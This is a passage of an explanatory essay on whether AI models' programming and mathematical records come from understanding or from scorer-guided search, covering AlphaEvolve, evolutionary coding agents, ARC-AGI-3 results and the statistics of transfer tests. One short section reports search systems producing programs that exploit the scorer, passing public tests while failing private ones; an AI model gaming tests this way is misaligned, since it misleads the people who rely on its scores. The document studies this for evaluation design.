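| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 53 | 1 | 66.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 45 | 1 | 53.7 |

A closeness of 100 means matching the players' records, so even the best models usually fell well short of them. Solving a puzzle and optimising the solution seem to be partly separate skills, since Gemini 3.8 Flash solved one more puzzle than Fable 5.1 but found new points on far fewer. Opus found 72 points and GPT-6 Astra found 32, but their closeness scores were statistically indistinguishable. Five of the 16 models found no new points.

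Many of the new points may be trade-offs that players never tried to find. In biggieblog's *Tracking the global Opus Magnum records*, a record keeper for another game from the same studio recalls that the TIS-100 leaderboard had four categories per puzzle and ran on an honour system. If players mostly competed in those categories, they had little reason to record the trade-offs in between. The three cycle records are harder to explain this way, because speed is an obvious thing to compete on.

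Within days, players had improved on most of the models' programs. The models may have found new ideas that players then refined, or those parts of the frontier may already have been easy to improve. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing each program with the nearest one on the old leaderboard to see whether the two differ in design or only by a few instructions.

### Six frames of Tetris

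A record from another game shows how understanding and search can combine. ThorWeb (2026), in *ThorWeb's NES Tetris "Mode B" in 00:36.789*, used tools that included language models to shorten a tool-assisted run. A tool-assisted run is a list of button presses prepared frame by frame in an emulator, software that imitates a games console.

The published run, from 2020, lasted 2,217 frames. The new run is identical for the first 1,671 frames. After that, the button presses come at different times, which changes the game's random numbers and therefore which pieces appear. The last L-shaped piece arrives five frames earlier and its final input takes four frames instead of five, so the new run is six frames shorter.

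Planning this requires knowing something about the program's hidden state, namely that the timing of a button press affects the random numbers. Although the record was new, its main idea was a trick that tool-assisted players have used for years. Once somebody knows the trick, an emulator can try different timings until one works.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve pairs language models with automatic search. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe in *AlphaEvolve*, the user supplies a starting program and a scorer, which is code that runs a candidate program and returns a number. The system picks some earlier programs, prompts a Gemini model for an improvement, scores the result and stores it for later rounds. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this to natural selection, with the model supplying the variation and the scores determining which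 programs survive.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices in the ordinary way takes 4³ = 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method for 2×2 matrices that takes seven instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks, so applying Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for both real and complex numbers.

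Some earlier methods also used fewer than 49 multiplications, but they didn't work on matrices made of blocks. This matters because the saving grows each time a method is applied to smaller blocks. A 1,024×1,024 matrix needs five levels of blocks (4⁵ = 1,024), and 48⁵ is about 10% less than 49⁵.

Gemini wrote a search program that found the 48-multiplication method, rather than writing down the method itself. The program began as a standard optimiser, which adjusts numbers step by step to reduce an error. Over 15 rounds of changes, Gemini added random noise to help the program explore and a penalty for numbers far from a whole or half number, so that an approximate answer could be rounded to an exact one. Both techniques are familiar in numerical optimisation, but the combination and the resulting method were new.

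A scorer also makes it much easier to succeed by trying many times. If one proposal in a thousand is an improvement, 3,000 proposals have a 95% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰), and the scorer will identify it. AlphaEvolve typically uses thousands of proposals. A model that proposes 999 useless changes for every good one hardly understands the program, but its final result looks the same as one from a model that understands the program well.

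Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve did better with stronger language models, which suggests that its proposals draw on the model's knowledge and aren't just random. The method doesn't depend on Google's system. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open version of the same approach, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

People also contribute by deciding what to score. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that, on over 50 open mathematical problems, the system matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. Most of these experiments took hours to set up, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and scores would guide AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. In cases like theirs, people did some of the abstraction when they designed the scorer, before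 the search began.

### New structure or better numbers

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve, covering six tasks from mathematics and ten from programming contests. The most common kind of edit tuned numbers in the program without changing its design. Changes to the design were rarer but more likely to raise the score.

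To test how much tuning alone could achieve, researchers had a standard optimiser adjust only the numbers in programs from the middle of a run, with 24 tries per program. In 13 of 15 cases, this matched or beat the best program from the entire run. In one task, which involves placing points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible, the full run scored 0.521, while a tuned program from partway through the run scored 0.886.

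So the later part of these runs did little that a tuning program couldn't do. This conclusion doesn't extend to the earlier part, because the optimiser started from designs the language model had already produced. Fifteen programs is also a small sample.

About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier in the same chain of programs. Pelleriti and colleagues count this as wasted effort. Some of it surely is, but repeatedly rewriting any program will involve deleting and restoring lines such as a closing bracket or `return best`.

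The researchers also replayed 36 breakthroughs by giving a model each original prompt ten more times. The replays almost never produced the same program, but they typically recovered 76% of its score. The prompts included earlier programs that already scored well, so a model could keep much of the score by returning something close to one of them, without finding the new idea again.

Search can also produce programs that exploit the scorer. On the contest problems, two of the four systems improved on the public tests but did worse on the private tests for at least 30% of the problems. The 100,000 extra tests in TIS-100 Bench matter because they can expose such programs.

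### Gains too small to measure

Some discoveries from late 2026 can't have come from running programs and keeping the fastest. Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks records for algorithms, lists an OpenAI result on multiplying whole numbers. The best earlier method needed a number of steps proportional to n log n for numbers with n digits. The new one needs

n · (log n)^(1 − 1.63 × 10⁻⁵⁵)

The difference is far too small for a scorer to detect by timing programs on any number that a computer could store, so the model had to reason about how the number of steps grows with n.

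Matrix multiplication has a similar example. If the number of steps grows as n^ω, the ordinary method has ω = 3, and repeated use of AlphaEvolve's method gives about 2.79. In November, OpenAI released a paper that claims to prove that the lowest possible ω is 9/4, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI生成手稿宣称破解矩阵乘法指数极限，OpenAI称结论仍待复核* (2026), a Chinese news report. Researchers already had a method that reached 9/4, and the paper argues that no method can do better. Testing candidate algorithms could never establish this, because the claim covers all possible algorithms. Outside researchers have yet to check the argument. Even if it is right, it shows only that 4×4 matrices need at least 12 multiplications or divisions, so it doesn't settle whether 48 can be improved.

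Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* that OpenAI's models also proved the Exponential Time Hypothesis false. The hypothesis was that a standard logic problem, finding values that satisfy a long list of short conditions, requires exponentially many steps in the worst case. Another OpenAI paper gives a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Research*. Linear programming means finding the best solution under a set of linear limits, and "strongly polynomial" means the number of steps doesn't depend on how large the numbers in the problem are.

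The results in OpenAI's collection don't look much like the product of sifting through thousands of random attempts. Proofs that a computer can check could also be found by such a search, but 凤凰网科技 reports that only about 42% of the collection's main results are in a form that a computer can check, and that each result took about three hours of model thinking on average. There was still some selection, since OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and the collection has 730 papers.

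These results are the clearest evidence that AI systems can reason about algorithms without depending on any particular program text. But most are proofs, and a system that can prove how an algorithm behaves may still make mistakes when writing a large program.

### Games without instructions

In the first version of Chollet's ARC puzzles, from 2019, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize reports that models didn't match people on this version until 2024.

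The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 (Willison, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*). It replaces the grids with small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. As in the rebuilding tests, the model can run the program but not read it.

At the start of June, Claude Opus 4.8 held the record with 1.5%. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) observed that it saw the games as objects and systems instead of pictures, so it had some of the right abstractions but couldn't use them to get past the early levels. Scores then rose very quickly. These are from ARC Prize's *Results*:

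| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |

GPT-5.6 had nearly mastered the grids but could hardly play the games. Its skill at inferring a rule from given examples evidently didn't carry over to tasks where it had to collect the examples itself.

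The jump to GPT-6 is partly due to the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses for the Astra version of the model on games that aren't public. Astra's best score was 62.7% in the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. It reached 99.9% in a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between turns, and the cost fell from about $26,000 to $19,000. Even the lowest reasoning setting scored 96.7% with that harness. Astra could evidently work out the rules but lost track of them when it had to rely on its own notes.

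ARC Prize had also tested about 500 members of the public. Astra, run at its highest reasoning setting with its reasoning preserved, used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person who completed the level. On average, it used about half as many. It can't have done this by trying every possibility in the game, since each try would have counted as an action. The low action counts are therefore better evidence against blind search than any of the records above.

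Astra's notes look like a model of a program. For example, `Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west` records the player's position, what it is carrying and its direction. In a separate test where Astra could run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, added rules for combat and moving guards as it met them, and wrote a script to check its predictions against what happened. *Tycho*, a system on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, uses this approach for every game. It builds a runnable model of the game, tries to prove the model wrong and uses it to plan. It scored 100% on the public games.

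But action counts don't include practice before the test. Astra may have trained on thousands of similar games, while most of the people had presumably never seen one like these. By Chollet's definition, that experience should count against Astra. ARC Prize considers the result a major milestone but doesn't claim it shows general intelligence. It points out that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world.

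### Telling search from abstraction

The disagreement over records is mostly about what produced them. Sceptics can accept that nobody had published the answer and still argue that a weak proposer with a good scorer will find new answers if it tries often enough. Others reply that there are so many possible programs that a search will fail unless something proposes sensible changes, and that choosing sensible changes already takes some understanding. Both sides are right about some cases. The tuning experiments support the sceptics' view of the later stages of AlphaEvolve-style runs, but the result on multiplying whole numbers is very hard to explain as trial and error.

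For TIS-100, the most useful test would be whether a model can reuse a trick. Suppose it sets a cycle record by having two nodes take turns, one reading a number while the other writes. A tester could then give it a different puzzle where the same idea helps but the old code doesn't work. If the model understands why the trick works, it should need far fewer attempts than a copy that never saw the first puzzle, but if it found the record by luck, it should have little advantage.

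It would also help to give an ordinary search program the same scorer and number of attempts. If random edits to the players' old programs produce as many new frontier points as Opus did, we can learn little about Opus from those points. A tester could also take the scorer away and ask the model to predict, before anyone runs a change, how many cycles it will save. A model that has worked out how the nodes wait for each other should usually be right, while one that searches blindly could only guess.

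## How should a test of transfer be designed?

A test of transfer compares a model's results on familiar tasks with its results on unfamiliar ones. A fair comparison is difficult, mainly because unfamiliar tasks also tend to be harder. A low score may also reflect a poor prompt, too small a budget or, as with GPT-5.4 in Brainfuck, a lack of tools. Publishing the tasks turns them into training material for the next models. Human participants could show how much harder the unfamiliar tasks are, but they are expensive to recruit, so few studies include them.

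A researcher can avoid much of this trouble by planning the whole comparison before running any model.

### Matched tasks

The plan starts with a claim specific enough to be wrong. "The model solves common exercises about as well after one requirement changes" is better than "the model understands programs", provided the researcher defines "about as well". In their agent study, Sharma and colleagues couldn't inspect the training data of closed models, so they claimed only that the esoteric languages have little public code, not that the tasks were formally out of distribution.

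The researcher then collects common exercises and writes an altered version of each. For example, the altered version of the ordinary bracket checker allows pairs to cross. The two versions use the same programming language, and their descriptions and reference solutions are about equally long. The researcher also includes a reworded copy of each original, with the same meaning, to measure how much of any drop in performance comes from new wording alone.

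To check the tests, two programmers solve each twin from its description, without seeing the tests or each other's code. If a program that fits the description fails, the tests are faulty, as they were for many tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. The original exercise's solution must also fail the twin's tests, or a model could pass by submitting it. For crossing brackets, the tests must include strings such as `([)]`, because the original stack solution and the new counter solution give the same result for every string without crossing pairs.

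Researchers should use the same prompt, tools, number of attempts and token limit for originals and twins, and choose these settings in advance using separate practice tasks. Otherwise they can keep adjusting the prompt if they hope for a high score, or stop early if they hope for a low one.

Testing with several limits on interpreter runs is even better, because a single low limit can hide differences between models. Sharma and colleagues allowed 3, 5, 15, 30 or unlimited runs per problem. Opus 4.6 improved with more runs in both Brainfuck and Befunge-98, but Sonnet 4.6 improved only in Befunge-98.

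### The excess drop

Suppose a model and a group of expert programmers attempt both versions, with these invented results:

| | Originals | Altered twins | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 95% | 70% | 25 points |
| Expert programmers | 90% | 80% | 10 points |

The excess drop is the model's drop minus the programmers' drop:

excess drop = (95 − 70) − (90 − 80) = 15 points

The programmers' 10-point drop is an estimate of how much harder the twins are. This added difficulty doesn't explain the other 15 points of the model's drop.

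The meaning of the 15-point excess drop depends on whether the programmers already know the original exercises. If they have never seen them, their own drop reflects only the added difficulty, so the excess measures how much the model relied on familiarity. If they know the originals well, they lose the benefit of familiarity too, so the excess shows only how much more the model relied on it than they did. In that case, an excess of zero could mean that both were reusing patterns.

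The calculation also assumes that the change makes the tasks harder by the same number of points for both. Economists make a similar assumption, called parallel trends, when they compare changes in two groups. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (2020) points out that this assumption can hold on one scale of measurement and fail on another.

This matters most for scores near 100%. The programmers' odds of success fell from 9:1 to 4:1, so the change multiplied them by 4/9. Applying the same factor to the model's original odds of 19:1 gives about 8.4:1, or a score of 89%. On this scale, added difficulty explains only about 6 points of the model's drop, and the excess is 19 points instead of 15.

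The choice of scale can reverse the conclusion. If a model's success rate falls from 98% to 90% and programmers' falls from 70% to 55%, the model has lost 8 points and the programmers 15. But the model's failure rate has risen fivefold, from 2% to 10%, while the programmers' has risen by half, from 30% to 45%.

It therefore helps to choose originals that neither group finds trivial and to report the result on more than one scale. *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026) used three scales for a comparison in which accuracy rose from 17% to 62% on the easy tier of a benchmark but only from 57% to 66% on real data. The benchmark gain was larger than the real-data gain on all three scales, but the share of it that did not carry over to real data was about 80% on two of them and 60% on the third.

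A ceiling can also make an inaccurate measurement look precise. In the simulations in *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor*, the measured difference between groups shrank towards zero and its confidence interval narrowed as more scores hit the limit.

### A real comparison with students

Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, compared small open models with 50 computer science students from an earlier study. Both had to predict the outputs of 20 short functions, in their original form and in disguised versions that behaved the same. The most heavily disguised version had meaningless names and a scrambled order of execution. The last column follows from the scores:

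| | Original | Disguised | Drop in points | Excess drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 40.5% | 31.1% | 9.4 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8% | 56.2% | 7.6 | −1.8 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0% | 33.0% | 12.0 | 2.6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.0% | 3.2% | 2.8 | −6.6 |

Most of SmolLM3's 12-point drop looks like ordinary difficulty when compared with the students' results. Without that comparison, it would look like a sign that the model depends on familiar names and layouts. Phi-4-mini has the smallest drop only because it had just six points to lose. Le and colleagues recognise this floor effect in their weakest models.

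The conditions weren't well matched, though. The models' scores are averages over 21 kinds of prompt, including some that were designed to distract them or that limited their answers to 50 tokens. The functions also came from a translated version of HumanEval, which the models may have seen in training.

### How many tasks are enough

If a model passes a share p of n tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is

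margin = 1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

For 80 tasks and a pass rate of 50%, the margin of error is 1.96 · √(0.25 / 80), or about 0.11, so the 95% interval runs from 39% to 61%. The formula fails at the extremes, where it gives a perfect score a margin of zero. Sharma and colleagues instead used the Wilson interval, which runs from 95.4% to 100% when all 80 tasks are passed.

The excess drop combines four scores, so it is less certain than any of them. If each of the invented scores came from 80 independent attempts, the results would be:

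| | Estimate in points | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers' drop | 10 | ±11 |
| Model's drop | 25 | ±11 |
| Excess drop | 15 | ±16 |

The last row shows that the difference between the two drops could be due to chance, so we can't conclude that the change affected the model more, even though the model's drop is clearly above zero and the programmers' drop isn't. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) warns against the same mistake when comparing how two models respond to a new prompt, and tests the difference directly.

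Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of tasks a study needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d, it is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · V / d²

where V is the variance for a single task. For the invented scores, V is 0.95 · 0.05 + 0.70 · 0.30 + 0.90 · 0.10 + 0.80 · 0.20, or about 0.51. With d = 0.15, the study needs about 177 pairs of tasks.

Paired analysis can reduce this number. Instead of comparing four averages, the researcher calculates the excess drop separately for each exercise and its twin, then averages the results. If one twin is unusually hard, the model and the programmers will both tend to fail it, and much of the effect cancels out. For two systems A and B tested on the same tasks, the standard error of the difference is

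SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r · SE_A · SE_B)

where r is the correlation between their results. If each passes half of 80 tasks and r is 0, the margin is 15.5 points. If r is 0.5, it is 11. The benefit is smaller near a ceiling, because a system that passes almost everything gives little information about which tasks are hard.

Repeated runs help too, because they average out the randomness in a model's answers. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calculates that two models scoring around 50% on HumanEval's 164 problems must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging over repeated runs. But repeated runs can't make up for a small or unrepresentative set of tasks.

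The researcher should also not count related tasks as independent. Eighty tasks built from 16 templates may provide little more information than 16 independent tasks. Miller found that accounting for groups of related questions tripled the standard error on one reading benchmark.

Results from small subgroups also need caution. The most experienced students in Le and colleagues' comparison scored 40.5% on the original functions and 55.6% on versions with misleading names. Le and colleagues take this as a sign that experts rely on structure instead of names. That may be true, but 55.6% could be as few as five right answers out of nine.

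### Programmers as a control group

One attempt at each version in 177 pairs makes 354 attempts. At half an hour each, they would take 177 hours of skilled work, not counting repeats.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gives an example of a careful human baseline. Professionals worked in the same environment as the AI agents, had their screens and audio recorded to prevent cheating, and earned bonuses for success and speed. METR kept 286 of about 460 attempts, discarding failures because it was measuring how long successful attempts take. A study of excess drops must keep the failures to calculate the programmers' pass rate.

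A model can start each task afresh, but a programmer who has just solved the ordinary bracket checker will remember it when given its twin. To avoid this, the researcher can split the programmers into two groups, give one group the original exercise and the other its twin, and swap the groups' roles for the next exercise. Mixing the order of the tasks keeps tiredness from affecting one version more than the other.

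Many benchmark reports say little about human baselines. An audit in *HumanVQA* (2026) found that 49 of 101 reports on benchmarks for models that process images and text included a human baseline, and only one stated a time limit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, calls for the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they had. A coding study could report the same details.

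Even a well-reported comparison can lead readers to confuse performance with competence, a distinction that Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, take from earlier work in cognitive science. A programmer who misreads a strange notation, or a model that wraps correct code in the wrong format, may fail a task despite being able to solve it. Giving both programmers and models a few practice tasks would remove some of these failures.

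Yang and colleagues used a control that is easier to run. They made the same edits to unfamiliar programs. This compares the same model on common and unfamiliar programs, so it avoids the differences between people and machines, but the two sets of programs have to be about equally hard.

### Checking the test and reporting the results

The researcher should also check that the method detects real effects and doesn't report false ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this for changes in models' behaviour. It compares two samples from the same model, which should show no difference, and includes cases with a known effect. For transfer, a researcher could finetune a small model on copies of the original exercises. If the model's excess drop doesn't grow, the test probably can't detect memorisation.

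The same paper decides in advance how small a difference must be to count as none, because failing to find an excess drop isn't evidence of transfer if the study was too small. To claim that the excess is within 5 points of zero, the whole interval should lie between −5 and 5. With a variance like the one above and no pairing, that takes about 780 pairs even if the measured excess is exactly zero.

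Reporting every outcome means including failed runs, models the researcher would otherwise leave out, and budgets that showed no effect. If a researcher tests 20 models at the usual 5% significance level and none has a real excess drop, on average one will still show a significant excess drop by chance. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects for all the comparisons it runs, not just the ones the researcher later reports.

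Results for individual tasks are useful too. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI didn't publish which SWE-Bench Pro tasks it had found broken, so other people can't simply remove them and recalculate the scores.

Publishing the tasks makes them less useful for later tests, because they enter training data. A program that generates new twins solves only part of this problem, because developers can train on its output. The researcher could publish the method, some examples and the result for each numbered task, and let an outside auditor inspect the rest. Once the tasks are public, the next study needs a new kind of change as well as new tasks.

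### Could a table of answers pass?

Even a perfect test measures only what a model's programs do. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that behaviour alone can't show that a system is intelligent. He imagined programmers who record every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. A machine then finds a recording that begins with the conversation so far and types the next line. In Block's view, this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though it can respond sensibly to anything for an hour.

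The coding equivalent is a table that pairs every possible task up to a certain length with a working program. It would pass both originals and twins, with no excess drop.

One objection is that the machine couldn't exist, since Block estimates that it might need 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against a definition of intelligence as the capacity for sensible responses. His reply seems right for an argument about a definition. Whether a system models programs abstractly also depends on how it gets its answers, not just on which answers it gives. But a test of a real model only has to rule out systems that could exist.

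Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, shows how a test can use random sampling to all but rule out memorisation. Suppose a system can handle at most half of a huge set of possible conversations. If a tester draws k of them at random, the chance that the system handles more than three-quarters of the sample is below e^(−k/16). For k = 300, that is less than one in 100 million. A system that scores this well can therefore almost certainly handle more than half of the whole set. If half of the set is too large for it to store, it can't have memorised the answers.

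This argument needs an assumption about the system's storage, and Block says that adding any such condition concedes that internal workings matter. Shieber accepts the condition but argues that it is extremely weak, because even a machine with as much storage as the universe couldn't get through a one-minute conversation by memorisation alone.

The same reasoning works for programs. Suppose a checker has to handle ten kinds of bracket, and a grid of 100 yes-or-no entries specifies which kinds may appear directly inside which. There are 2¹⁰⁰ such grids, or about 10³⁰, and each requires a program that behaves differently. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin et al., 2025) estimates that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. The models it measured had at most 1.5 billion parameters, but if the figure holds at a trillion parameters, a model of that size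 could store only one bit for every 350 quadrillion grids. Even if the estimate is a thousand times too low, a model that solves nearly all of 300 randomly chosen grids must be using something far more compact than a list of answers.

It may not be using much more than a template, however. Once the ten-line bracket checker knows all ten kinds of bracket, two more lines just before `stack.append(ch)` are enough for every grid:

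```python
if stack and not allowed[stack[-1]][ch]:
    return False
```

A model could remember this program and copy each new grid from the prompt into `allowed`, without working out why the problem needs a stack. Testing it on more grids wouldn't reveal this, because the same program solves them all. The tester would have to change an assumption built into the program, for example by dropping the grid and letting pairs cross.
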